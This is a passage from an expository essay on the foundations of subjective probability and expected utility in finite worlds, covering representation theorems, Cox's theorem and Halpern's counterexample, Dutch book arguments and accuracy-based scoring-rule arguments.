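Calculus shows why the axiom is enough. When every state pays the same sum x, the rate between states 1 and 2 is the slope of V₁ at x divided by the slope of V₂ at x. If this ratio is the same at every x, then V₁ is a multiple of V₂ plus a constant. When this holds for every pair of states, we can write each term as pᵢU(xᵢ) plus a constant, with a single utility U and p's that add up to 1. An earlier version by Hens (1989), in *A Characterization of Subjective Expected Utility*, covers prizes of several goods. It requires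 only that, for each pair of states, some good have a constant rate along some certainty line.

The credences are unique only if money is worth the same to her in every kind of weather. A rate of 5 cents to 2 would also fit someone who considers a dry day and a downpour equally likely but values a dollar two and a half times as much on a dry day.

Wakker and Zank also give a theorem that doesn't need smooth preferences. It compares gaps between prizes, as Davidson and Suppes did, but any state can replace the coin. Suppose that raising her payment in a downpour from $10 to $14 exactly makes up for a certain loss on a dry day, and that raising it from $14 to $19 makes up for the same loss. The two raises are then worth the same to her. *Tradeoff consistency* requires that measurements of these raises in other states never conflict with this one. Tradeoff consistency, continuity, a complete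 and transitive ranking, and a preference for better prizes in every state together imply that she maximises expected utility. Her probability is unique unless she is indifferent among all the prizes.

### Mixing acts with the weather

*Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (Gul 1992) relies on continuity and an analogue of the independence axiom. Gul mixes two acts using an ordinary event instead of Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel. *Maxmin expected utility through statewise combinations* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren 2000) explains how this works when the prizes form an interval of numbers.

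Two acts f and h can be combined state by state, using a mixing event such as a dry day. Suppose that in a downpour f pays $4 and h pays $10. In that state, the *statewise combination* of h and f pays the sum that the woman likes exactly as much as a bet that pays $10 on a dry day and $4 otherwise. This sum is $7 if her credence in a dry day is 0.5 and she values money in proportion to its amount. We find the combination's payments in the other states in the same way. *Act-independence* requires that her preference between f and g stay the same when each is combined with h over the same event.

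These combinations exist only if every bet has a prize exactly as good as it. If her credence in a dry day is strictly between 0 and 1, then between any two prizes she values differently there must be a third, and then more between those, so there must be infinitely many prizes.

Act-independence is less immediately appealing than independence for a roulette wheel, because the payment in a downpour depends on how she values a bet on a dry day. Wakker and Zank call it a variation on an older axiom, which they find most appealing when uncertainty resolves in stages. *Choquet Expected Utility with a Finite-State Space* (Chew and Karni, 1994) shows that act-independence is equivalent, under mild conditions, to an axiom called commutativity.

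A rich set of prizes isn't enough to give an agent a single probability. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues keep the interval of prizes but weaken act-independence and add an axiom that favours smoothing payoffs across states. Their agent has a set of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. This rule can reproduce the urn commenter's preferences. Suppose that in his set the probability of red is always 1/3, while green's ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. If a win has utility 1 and a loss 0, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for a bet on red, 1/6 for green, 2/3 for "green or blue" and 1/2 for "red or blue". Offering him finer sums of money wouldn't reduce the set to a single probability, so the case against him still depends on whether he ought to accept independence.

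### Splitting an event until two acts balance

Abdellaoui and Wakker measure with events again, but replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first, an Archimedean condition, rules out any infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that the agent considers possible. It always holds in a finite world. The second is *solvability*. Suppose act f is worse than act g, but would be better than g if we improved its prize from β to γ throughout an event B. Then B must have a part such that improving the prize on that part alone makes f exactly as good as g.

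Given solvability, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy P1 to P5 and the Archimedean condition. Her probability function is then unique, and her utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This theorem covers only a very few finite worlds, because solvability is hard to satisfy when an event can't be split.

An *atom* is an event that the agent considers possible but that can't be divided into two parts she also considers possible. In the woman's three-state world, each kind of weather is an atom. Suppose she considers drizzle likelier than a downpour. Let f be a bet that never pays and g a bet that pays in a downpour. Changing f to pay in drizzle would make it better than g, so solvability requires some part of drizzle to be exactly as likely as a downpour. But the only parts of drizzle are drizzle itself, which is likelier, and the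 impossible event, which is less likely. The same argument works for any two atoms of unequal likelihood. So if there is one atom, solvability implies that the whole world consists of equally likely atoms, apart from null events. If there are n atoms, each has probability 1/n.

Solvability also restricts the prizes. Suppose prizes have three levels of value, say nothing, $5 and $10. Getting $5 only in a downpour is better than getting nothing but worse than getting $10 only in a downpour. Solvability then requires a part of the downpour such that getting $10 only in that part is exactly as good as getting $5 in the whole of it, but again the only parts are all of it and none of it. So there can be only two levels of prize, although several prizes may share a level.

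Abdellaoui and Wakker don't think it is very restrictive to require equally likely atoms, because such atoms can generate every probability that is a rational number. Ten of them could represent the woman's credences, with five for a dry day, three for drizzle and two for a downpour. But she would then need a way to split a downpour into two equally likely halves, which the coin provided before.

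They also say that adapting solvability axioms from their earlier work would allow more than two levels of prize, for example any set of equally spaced utilities. Equal spacing would help because, if the n states are equally likely and the levels are one unit apart, every expected utility is a multiple of 1/n. Raising the prize by one level in one state changes the expected utility by exactly 1/n, so a series of such raises can't skip the expected utility of any other act. The prizes would then be much like those of Davidson and Suppes.

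### Unequal atoms in an infinite world

Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, allows atoms that aren't equally likely. His theorems are about comparative probability, so they yield credences but no utilities. They assume *monotone continuity*, which means that if every event in a shrinking sequence is at least as likely as A, then so is the part that all of them share. In addition, the ranking must satisfy one of these conditions:

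- *Unlikely atoms*: some event that contains no atoms is at least as likely as its complement.
- *Third-order atom-swarming*: for every atom there is a finite or countably infinite collection of separate events, each less likely than the atom, that we can sort into three groups so that each group as a whole is at least as likely as the atom.

Under either condition, exactly one countably additive probability agrees with the ranking. (Countable additivity is additivity over infinite lists of separate events, which Savage didn't require.)

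Neither condition can hold in a finite world. An event without atoms contains no state that the agent considers possible, so it can't be as likely as its complement. The least likely atom can't have a swarm, because the only events less likely than it are null, and a union of finitely many null events is also null. Mackenzie conjectures that one group would be enough instead of three, but the least likely atom would violate that condition too.

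His theorems do help with an awkward consequence of P6, that the agent must give zero credence to the hypothesis that the universe has at most N configurations. Suppose she is 99% confident that there are exactly 1,000 configurations, all equally likely, and spreads the other 1% over an infinite range of possibilities without atoms. Each configuration has probability 0.00099. The atomless part has probability 0.01, so we can cut it into pieces less likely than one configuration and sort them into three groups, each more likely than a configuration. She therefore satisfies atom-swarming, and her credences are unique. She would lose this guarantee if the atomless part's probability fell below about 0.003, which is too small to form three such groups.

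An infinite world can even consist entirely of atoms. Suppose the first comet will arrive in year 1 with probability 1/4, and the probability for each later year is 3/4 of that for the year before. Every year is then an atom, and the years after it form a large enough swarm.

### Conditions of measurement

| Theorem | Number of states | What must be rich or specially arranged | Is the probability unique? |
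|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Suppes | any | at least five prizes, equally spaced; an event with credence 1/2; enough prizes to measure every event | yes, but it need not be additive |
| Wakker and Zank | finite, at least two | a continuum of prizes | yes |
| Gul | finite | a continuum of prizes | yes |
| Hens | finite | a continuum of prizes, with smooth preferences | yes |
| Abdellaoui and Wakker | finite or infinite | events that split until acts balance; in a finite world, equally likely states and two levels of prize | yes |
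| Mackenzie | infinite | an atomless event at least as likely as its complement, or a swarm around every atom | yes, among countably additive ones |

None of these conditions seems more of a demand of reason than P6. Under Suppes's tests, a pure axiom of rationality must still hold when we remove part of the model, and it must follow from the existence of the numerical representation. The requirement of a continuum of prizes fails both, because it no longer holds if we cut the prizes to five, and the woman's five consequences have a suitable probability and utility without it. Equal likelihood passes the first test, because equally likely states remain so when we remove some of them, but it fails the second. As a demand on belief, it would be worse than P6, since she would have to consider a downpour exactly as likely as a dry day no matter how dark the clouds were.

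Divisible prizes are easier to accept because they don't conflict with her evidence about the weather. But whether prizes are divisible depends on what she can win, and divisible prizes help only with finite models, not with a finite universe. If the universe has finitely many possible configurations, and what she ends up with is part of a configuration, then there are only finitely many consequences too.

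The measurement theorist replies that these conditions make it possible to measure credences and were never meant as demands on the agent. A balance can show that one stone is heavier than another, but we need standard weights to find a stone's weight in grams, and nothing is wrong with the stone if we lack them. Similarly, equally spaced prizes allow an experimenter to measure a person's credences, but a person without such prizes is not irrational. Suppes treats the bread distributor this way, since his theory doesn't cover the distributor's situation. Abdellaoui and Wakker likewise recommend their axioms partly because the axioms show more directly how to get probabilities and utilities from preferences. They consider the choice between their axioms and P6 a matter of taste.

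On this view, prizes that are only nearly divisible may be good enough. Suppose the smallest coin is a cent, and the woman values small sums in proportion to their amount. She accepts a bet that gains her $1 if there is no downpour and loses her $4 if there is one, but refuses it if the loss is $4.01. Her credence in a downpour must then be between 0.1996 and 0.2. Davidson and Suppes were more cautious. They thought the precision of physical measurement could justify using infinite sets in physics, but they considered it still very much an open question whether anyone could measure beliefs and values in numbers at all.

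Measuring a belief is also different from justifying it. Suppes imagines a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Some credences that his next grapes will be rotten would be unreasonable for him, but neither Suppes's axioms nor Savage's exclude them.

The reply defends the structure axioms well, but it weakens the argument from a representation theorem to a norm that was supposed to cover every rational agent. If the structure axioms are only conditions of measurement, we can conclude nothing from the theorem about agents in situations where those conditions fail. The comparison with the balance also assumes there is a weight to measure. With one prize and no coin, the racegoer satisfies P1 to P5, but no probability agrees with his ranking, so there is no probability for a better instrument to measure. Divisible sums of money would reveal a conflict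 in his preferences, but only if he has, or ought to have, preferences about those sums.

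## Jeffrey's and Cox's theorems on finite domains

The theorems so far all start from preferences among gambles, whether the gambler can split the events or only the prizes. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) uses preferences without gambles, and a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946 uses neither.

### Preferences between propositions

In Jeffrey's theory, states, acts and consequences are all propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. "I take the umbrella" is in the ranking along with "it rains". Each proposition has a probability P and a utility U, which Jeffrey calls its desirability. For any two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

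U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the woman at the front door believes to degree 0.6 that she will take the umbrella, whatever the weather. "It rains" then covers four possibilities.

| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| She takes it, drizzle | 0.18 | 8 |
| She takes it, downpour | 0.12 | 4 |
| She leaves it, drizzle | 0.12 | 5 |
| She leaves it, downpour | 0.08 | 0 |

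The products add up to 2.52, and dividing by the probability of rain, 0.5, gives "it rains" a utility of 5.04. If she were certain to take the umbrella, its utility would be 6.4, so how bad the news of rain is depends on what she expects to do. Taking the umbrella still has a utility of 7.2 and leaving it 6.5.

Savage's agent has no probabilities for its own acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours Jeffrey's theory partly because the theory treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) explains that Jeffrey's theory also avoids Savage's impossible acts, because its agent combines prospects only with "or", without changing their probabilities.

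Probabilities for one's own acts also raise a problem. By the formula, "I take the umbrella or I leave it" is worse than "I take it" only if she gives some probability to leaving it. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, asks why she should, if the choice is hers and she prefers to take it. If she is certain to take it, one version of the theory removes "I leave it" from the ranking. Jeffrey's 1978 version keeps it but gives every proposition of probability zero the same utility as a proposition that must be true. Because she is certain to take the umbrella, taking it has that utility too, so she is indifferent between taking it and leaving it. The theory therefore gives a useful comparison of options only to an agent that is unsure what it will do.

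People also dispute whether these utilities should guide choice. In an example Broome discusses, you and your twin each choose to act nice or nasty. You get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you believe to degree 0.9 that your twin will do the same as you. The utility of acting nice is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the utility of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no influence on your twin's, and you get more by acting nasty whatever your twin does. Broome thinks the theory is safe as an account of the goodness of prospects, even if it is wrong about what to do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that one can combine Jeffrey's framework with different rules of choice, including causal ones. On either view, the norm of maximizing expected utility needs a further argument.

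### The axioms and a cancelled race

The theorem comes from Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. The agent's ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy two more axioms:

- *Averaging*: if A and B can't both be true and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each of them.
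- *Impartiality*: suppose A, B and C exclude one another, A and B are equally good, and C is not as good or as bad as they are. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", the same holds when any other proposition that excludes A and B replaces C.

Impartiality provides a test of equal probability. Let A and B both have utility 5, and let C have utility 10 and probability 0.1. If A has probability 0.1 and B has probability 0.3, then "A or C" has utility 7.5 and "B or C" has utility 6.25. These utilities would be equal only if A and B were equally probable. Broome admits that this explanation already assumes expected utility, which is awkward because the axiom is supposed to help establish expected utility. He thinks Savage's P4 has the same weakness.

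These axioms don't include a sure-thing principle, and Broome stresses that averaging is much weaker than independence. The urn commenter's four preferences can therefore satisfy all the axioms. He only has to believe that green is a little less likely if he bets on green, and that "red or blue" is a little less likely if he bets on that. To show that his preferences are inconsistent with the axioms, we have to add the assumption that the colour of the ball doesn't depend on his bet.

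Bolker's theorem also requires the propositions to form a complete atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. It is complete if it also contains every infinite "or" of its members, and atomless if every proposition that could be true splits into two that could be true. Broome splits Savage's swim with friends into swimming with and without cramp, and then splits cramp into drowning and not drowning. An atomless algebra lets this splitting continue forever, which is impossible in a finite algebra. In the woman's model, it stops at propositions such as "I take the umbrella and it pours".

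Without atomlessness, the other axioms don't guarantee a probability. The racegoer whose ranking of five horses fits no probability is a counterexample. Suppose his race may be cancelled, which he would welcome, and he doesn't otherwise care which horse wins. He thinks horse 1 is less likely to win than horse 2, so he would rather hear "the race is cancelled or horse 1 wins" than "the race is cancelled or horse 2 wins", because the first makes cancellation more likely. Suppose he ranks all news of this form in the same way, so that the less likely he considers a set of horses, the better the news that the race is cancelled or one of them wins. He considers all news that rules out cancellation equally bad.

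His preferences are complete and transitive, and continuity is automatic in a finite world. Averaging holds because adding horses to news that allows cancellation always makes the news worse. Impartiality never applies, because it requires two separate sets of horses to pass the test for equal probability, and his ranking of the horses has no ties. But no P and U represent his preferences, because P would have to agree with that ranking, and no probability does. In an atomless algebra, the agent could trim one proposition little by little until it exactly matched another, and impartiality would then apply.

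Like P6, atomlessness is a structure axiom that conflicts with the hypothesis that the universe has at most N configurations. Savage's agent must give that hypothesis zero credence, and Bolker's agent can't include it among its propositions.

### Infinitely many propositions and many probabilities

Savage's agent pays for its infinite world but gets a unique probability. Bolker's agent usually doesn't. Given one P and U, let m be the utility of a proposition that is bound to be true, and choose a small number c. The new functions

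P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c(U(A) − m)] and U′(A) = [U(A) − m] / [1 + c(U(A) − m)]

satisfy Jeffrey's formula and rank every proposition as before, provided that the expression 1 + c(U(A) − m) is always positive.

In the umbrella example, m is 6.92 and "it stays dry" has a utility of 8.8. With c = 0.1, the probability of a dry day rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.188 = 0.594. Under the new description, bad outcomes are less likely but worse, and the two changes offset each other in every comparison. So her preferences don't determine whether she thinks a dry day is more likely than rain. They determine the ratio of two probabilities only when she finds the two propositions equally good.

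Here the agent's ranking does not determine unique probabilities, even though it covers infinitely many propositions. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explain this by noting that Savage's theory uses preferences about gambles the agent may think impossible. Omitting those gambles makes the theory more realistic but leaves fewer preferences from which to determine the probabilities.

The probability is unique if utility has no upper or lower limit. It would be odd if rationality required this, and Broome calls Jeffrey's condition for such preferences "intuitively opaque". A comment under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another way to get uniqueness: taking judgements of comparative probability as basic alongside preferences. But then the axioms for those judgements need their own defence.

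Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a version of Jeffrey's theorem on finite algebras. The main one is *projectivity*, which Fishburn paraphrases in terms of probabilities and utilities. It applies to several rows of four propositions, A, B, C and D. Each row's product is the utility gap from A to B, times the gap from C to D, times the probabilities of all four propositions. If the products for all the rows add up to zero, B is at least as good as A in every row, and D is at least as good as C in every row except the last, then C must be at least as good as D in the last row.

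This is easy to see once we have numbers, because none of the earlier products is negative and so the last can't be positive. Scott's cancellation conditions were also easy to see given numbers. But the racegoer could see a violation of those conditions as a series of exchanges that costs him money, and it is hard to think of a trade that corresponds to a product of two utility gaps. Fishburn says that projectivity has little intuitive appeal. Domotor's finite version also lacks Bolker's strong uniqueness results.

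### Cox's two functions

Cox represents the plausibility of V given U as a real number, Bel(V|U). He assumes that the plausibility of "not V" depends only on the plausibility of V, through some function S. He also assumes that the plausibility of "V and W" depends only on that of V and that of W given V, through some function F. For example, how plausible the woman finds "it rains and the bus is late" depends only on how plausible she finds rain and how plausible she finds a late bus if it rains.

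Cox argues that if S and F are smooth enough, some rescaling turns the plausibilities into probabilities and F into multiplication. For example, someone who reports the square of every probability is still using probability theory, since taking square roots recovers the probabilities. The argument would support Probabilism and the formula behind conditioning, but not the maximisation of expected utility. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called it the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory".

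The proof depends on a property of F. Suppose the woman is sure that the day will be wet. Let z be the plausibility of wind on a wet day, y that of thunder if it is wet and windy, and x that of hail if there is thunder as well. She can work out the plausibility of wind, thunder and hail together in two ways, by combining x with F(y, z) or by combining F(x, y) with z. The results must agree, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

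This property is called *associativity*. Cox proved that any smooth enough function that is associative for all numbers is multiplication after a suitable rescaling of the numbers. But the weather argument establishes associativity only for numbers x, y and z that occur in a chain of four events, each containing the next. With three states there are only 98 such chains.

### Halpern's twelve states

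Halpern (1999) exploits this gap in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* by constructing beliefs about twelve states. The states come in four groups of three, and each state has a weight. Almost all the plausibilities are ratios of these weights.

| Group | Weights | First state, given the first two | First two states, given the group | First state, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
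| A | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| B | 5, 6, 8 (each × 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| C | 3, 8, 8 (each × 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| D | 3, 2, 14 (each × 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The last entry for group D would be 3/19 if it followed the weights. Halpern moves a tiny amount δ from the first state of D to the second, but only when the evidence leaves all three states of D open. In every row, F must combine the two plausibilities in the middle columns into the one on the right. The next step is to combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19.

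1. Start with the last two. Row B gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, and row D gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.
2. Start with the first two. Row A gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and row C gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

The results differ, so F isn't associative. Cox's requirements don't force them to agree, because none of the roughly 244 million chains of four events on twelve states has these three plausibilities in succession. Halpern proves that the beliefs meet those requirements, with S(x) = 1 − x and a function F that is strictly increasing between 0 and 1 and as smooth as desired. He also proves that no rescaling makes the beliefs obey the multiplication rule.

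The believer satisfies Probabilism, since her plausibilities on any fixed evidence are additive and sum to 1. She goes wrong when the evidence changes. While she hasn't ruled out any state in D, she weights its first two states in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ, but when she learns that one of these two is the true state, she switches to 3 to 2. So the example mainly undermines Cox's theorem as a defence of conditioning in finite worlds. Her mistake is tiny because δ is tiny. Halpern conjectures that all beliefs that meet Cox's requirements are close to probabilities in some sense, but he says it isn't clear how to define "close".

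The logician Jeff Paris had already published a rigorous proof in 1994. It also assumes that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there are chains of four events whose plausibilities come as close to those numbers as we like. The weather argument then establishes associativity for a dense set of triples, and because F is continuous, associativity holds for all triples. A finite world has only finitely many chains, so it can't satisfy Paris's assumption.

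### Repairing the theorem

One can assume associativity outright. Halpern had written that Cox overlooked the gap, but Snow pointed out that Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes associativity for all numbers. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepts the correction and shows that the theorem then holds in finite worlds, provided that S also satisfies two equations for all numbers. One says that negating twice changes nothing. The other is

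y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

If S(x) = 1 − x, both sides equal y − x, but Halpern finds it hard to see the equation as a natural requirement on S in general. These assumptions also restrict how F and S treat plausibility values that the agent doesn't assign to anything. Associativity and smoothness already make F equivalent to multiplication up to a rescaling of plausibilities, so assuming them means assuming much of the conclusion.

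Another repair is to add coin tosses until the plausibilities are dense. Halpern proves that if the agent's beliefs extend to a larger world that satisfies Paris's assumptions, they can be rescaled into probabilities. The believer with twelve states therefore has no such extension, just as the racegoer couldn't add two fair tosses without changing his ranking. But the larger world must be infinite, and Halpern objects that the agent has to form beliefs about events it had no interest in.

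Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, defends density differently. He argues that Cox was looking for a logic, and that a logic should work for any subject, or at least handle three unrelated propositions with arbitrary plausibilities. The same F and S must then apply to every problem, so all the problems together can supply a dense set of values even if each is finite. Halpern proves a version of the theorem for such a family of problems, and thinks this approach fits the outlook of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who championed Cox's theorem and insisted on starting from finite sets. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) notes that a lemma in Jaynes's own proof holds only for an infinite set.

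This is the most persuasive of the repairs, and one extra problem is enough to rule out Halpern's believer. Suppose she also follows a race between four horses with weights 3, 2, 6 and 8. Horse 1 has a plausibility of 3/5 among the first two horses, the first two have 5/11 among the first three, and the first three have 11/19 among all four. If she uses the same F as before, horse 1's plausibility must be both 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19. She could avoid this by using a different F for the race, but she has already agreed that, within one problem, the two plausibilities determine the plausibility of the conjunction whatever the events are about. It would be strange if this stopped being true when she turned to another problem.

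A bounded agent still can't comply exactly. Suppose it stores each plausibility as one of 256 values, with one reserved for impossibility and one for certainty. If it considers every coin toss equally uncertain, each additional head should make an unbroken run of heads less plausible, because F is strictly increasing. By the 255th toss, the agent has run out of intermediate values, so it must either treat a longer run as no less plausible than a shorter one or call the longer run impossible. Halpern notes that all the versions of Cox's theorem he knows exclude beliefs with only finitely many grades.

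More recent proposals get richness from another source or change the requirements. *The Cox Theorem* assigns plausible values to unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, as well as to events. These values must change with the units, so if the best guess is 10 in degrees Celsius, the best guess in Fahrenheit must be 50. Because quantities can be rescaled freely, the plausible values cover the whole real line even if there are few states, and Halpern's example no longer applies. The main premise is that the plausible value of a sum depends only on the plausible values of its parts. The urn commenter would reject this premise because he thinks the unknown odds of green and of blue cancel out when he holds both bets.

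*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) gives a uniqueness result specifically for finite problems and finite approximations of infinite ones. Each of its requirements preserves some property of classical propositional logic, so they seem more like demands of reason than the density assumption does. But the agent has to state all its information as a logical formula. This is easy for "the sky is overcast" but harder for the woman's impression that these clouds look worse than yesterday's.

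Most of these versions also assume that a plausibility is a single real number. Halpern calls this a strong assumption, because it implies that the agent can compare any two events. Van Horn admits that the assumption is controversial and that some theories use two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a proposition and one for how far it supports the negation. He replies that one number is simpler and that theories with two lack the simple rule of maximising expected utility. That may be a good reason for an engineer to choose the Bayesian approach, but it can't persuade someone who still asks why they should maximise expected utility.

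## Betting losses, dominated choices and inaccurate beliefs

Cox asked which rules plausibilities must follow if they combine in an orderly way. Other arguments concern the harm to an agent whose credences break the probability axioms. De Finetti argued that such an agent can lose money for certain, and later writers argued that its beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be. The statistician Abraham Wald asked instead which ways of choosing have no better alternative, and found that they are the Bayesian ones. Two states are enough to set out all of these arguments, so they do not use P6.

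### Two bets for $1.20

A man believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. Suppose a credence of 0.6 makes him willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if he is right. He buys one bet on rain and one against it, for $1.20 in total. Exactly one of them pays, so he loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this that the agent accepts one at a time and that together lose money in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark of Ramsey's. De Finetti turned it into the theorem that a list of betting prices allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability function yields those prices.

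If the agent has a price for every event, three $1 bets are always enough to exploit a violation of the probability axioms. Suppose the woman with the umbrella will buy or sell a $1 bet on drizzle for 30 cents, on a downpour for 20 cents and on rain for 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her the bet on rain and buys the other two from her, so she pays 60 cents and receives 50. If it rains, she wins $1 on rain but owes $1 on either drizzle or a downpour. If it stays dry, no bet pays out. She loses 10 cents either way.

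When she prices only some events, the proof uses some geometry. Her prices form a point q with one coordinate for each event. Each state has a point v, with 1 for every event that occurs in that state and 0 for the others. The man's prices are (0.6, 0.6), and the two state points are (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that a list of prices comes from a probability exactly when it is a weighted average of the state points. The set of all such averages is called the *hull*, which for the man is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

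1. Suppose q lies outside the hull, and let g be the point of the hull nearest to q. For the man, g is (0.5, 0.5).
2. Seen from g, the directions to q and to any state point v are at least 90° apart. Otherwise a small step from g towards v would stay inside the hull and come closer to q.
3. Use the differences between q and g as the stakes. The man's stakes are 10 cents on each event, so he pays 12 cents and gets back 10. By step 2, the agent's loss in every state is at least the squared distance between q and g, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for him. Stakes ten times as large give the loss of 20 cents.
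4. Now suppose q lies inside the hull. If we average the agent's gains over the states, using the probabilities that yield q, the result is zero for any set of bets. So the bets can't lose in every state.

The plane through g perpendicular to the line from g to q separates the prices from all the state points. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018), which builds on de Finetti's insight, treats a sure-loss book as such a *separating hyperplane*. The same theorem is a foundation of finance. As *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) explains, market prices allow no riskless profit exactly when some probability makes every trade fair.

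The stakes don't have to be infinitely divisible. The state points have only 0s and 1s as coordinates, so the hull's flat faces have equations with whole-number coefficients, which can be used as stakes in dollars. The theorem's assumptions are about how people value bets and, unlike those of Savage's theorem, don't implicitly require anything infinite.

### What the bettor has to grant

A person's price for a $1 bet equals her credence only if each dollar is worth the same to her however much she has. Suppose the woman has $100 and her utility for money is its logarithm, so each further dollar matters a little less. She thinks rain is exactly as likely as not. She would pay at most $38.20 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, and would charge at least $61.80 to sell the same bet. Neither price matches her credence of 0.5. For a $1 bet the prices are 49.9 and 50.1 cents, which is why de Finetti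 wanted small stakes. Divisible money makes such stakes possible. But stakes can also be too small, because people have what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

The Dutch book argument also assumes that the price someone would pay for two bets together is the sum of the prices he would pay for each. The encyclopedia describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both, because he might have to walk home. A bookmaker who needs him to accept both bets therefore can't guarantee him a loss. Paying him in utility instead of money would avoid this problem, but utility can't be handed over directly. Raffle tickets come close if he values them in proportion to his chance of winning, but that assumes expected utility for known chances, as Anscombe and Aumann did.

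Finally, she needs one price at which she will both buy and sell. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (Flaminio, 2021) describes de Finetti's game as one whose rules force the bookmaker to set fair prices. The urn commenter has no such price for green. If his probabilities for green range from 1/6 to 1/2, he might pay up to about 17 cents for a $1 bet on green and charge at least 50 cents to sell one. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, because every trade he accepts, and so every combination of them, has an expected gain of zero or more under every probability in his set. Avoiding sure loss therefore doesn't require him to have a single probability for green. The Dutch book argument yields one only because it assumes that the agent has a single price for each bet.

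Someone with incoherent prices can also refuse to bet, or may profit if people buy bets from him. The man with two credences of 0.6 could sell both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", a sure gain available only to incoherent agents. He answers it by letting agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, so that coherent agents don't miss out on bargains. The example still shows that a possible loss is by itself a poor reason to change one's beliefs.

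The encyclopedia finds more promise in a reading that it attributes to Ramsey, on which the loss is only a symptom of how the man values bets. He puts a value of $1.20 on a package that is certain to pay $1, because his valuation depends on how the package is described. That is a fault even if no bookmaker ever exploits it. But he arrives at $1.20 only if he multiplies each prize by his credence that he will win it and adds the results. So the argument supports Probabilism for people who already weigh prizes this way. Because it assumes this weighing, it can't also be a reason to maximise expected utility.

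### Closer to the truth in every state

The *accuracy* argument, which involves no betting, treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and penalises it according to its distance from that value. The usual penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared error summed over the events. The man's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain get a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.50 either way, so he can be sure that they are more accurate than his own without knowing whether it will rain.

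The improvement of 0.02 equals the squared distance in the betting proof because both results use the same geometry. The penalty in a state is the squared distance from the credences to that state's point. The directions from g to q and from g to each state point are at least 90° apart, so g is closer than q to every state point.

The philosopher James Joyce made this into an argument for Probabilism in 1998, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* credits him with the original version. De Finetti had already proved the theorem for squared error. Predd and colleagues prove it for every continuous penalty that is *strictly proper*, which means that anyone with a given probability for an event expects that number, and no other, to get the lowest penalty. For any finite list of events:

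- every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every state;
- no coherent set of credences has a rival that does at least as well in every state.

They add up a separate penalty for each event. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) shows that, for finite worlds, the penalty need not be such a sum.

The accuracy argument depends largely on strict propriety. Suppose the woman thinks dry, drizzle and downpour equally likely, and we score only her credences in these three states. If we measure distance from the truth by raising each error to a positive power other than 2, she will expect some other credences to be more accurate than her own, so the measure is not strictly proper.

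| Penalty | Credence of 1/3 in each state | A rival | The rival's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.33 | 0 in each state | 1.00 |
| Squared error | 0.67 | none is better in every state | |
| Cubed error | 0.370 | 0.41 in each state | 0.343 |

With cubed error, a set of credences that sums to 1.23 scores better than a coherent set whatever the weather turns out to be, and any power other than 2 causes this kind of problem. (Squared error is strictly proper, but so are some other penalties, such as the logarithmic score.) Someone who wants to derive Probabilism from accuracy must therefore explain why cubed error is the wrong measure without appealing to the fact that it favours incoherent credences.

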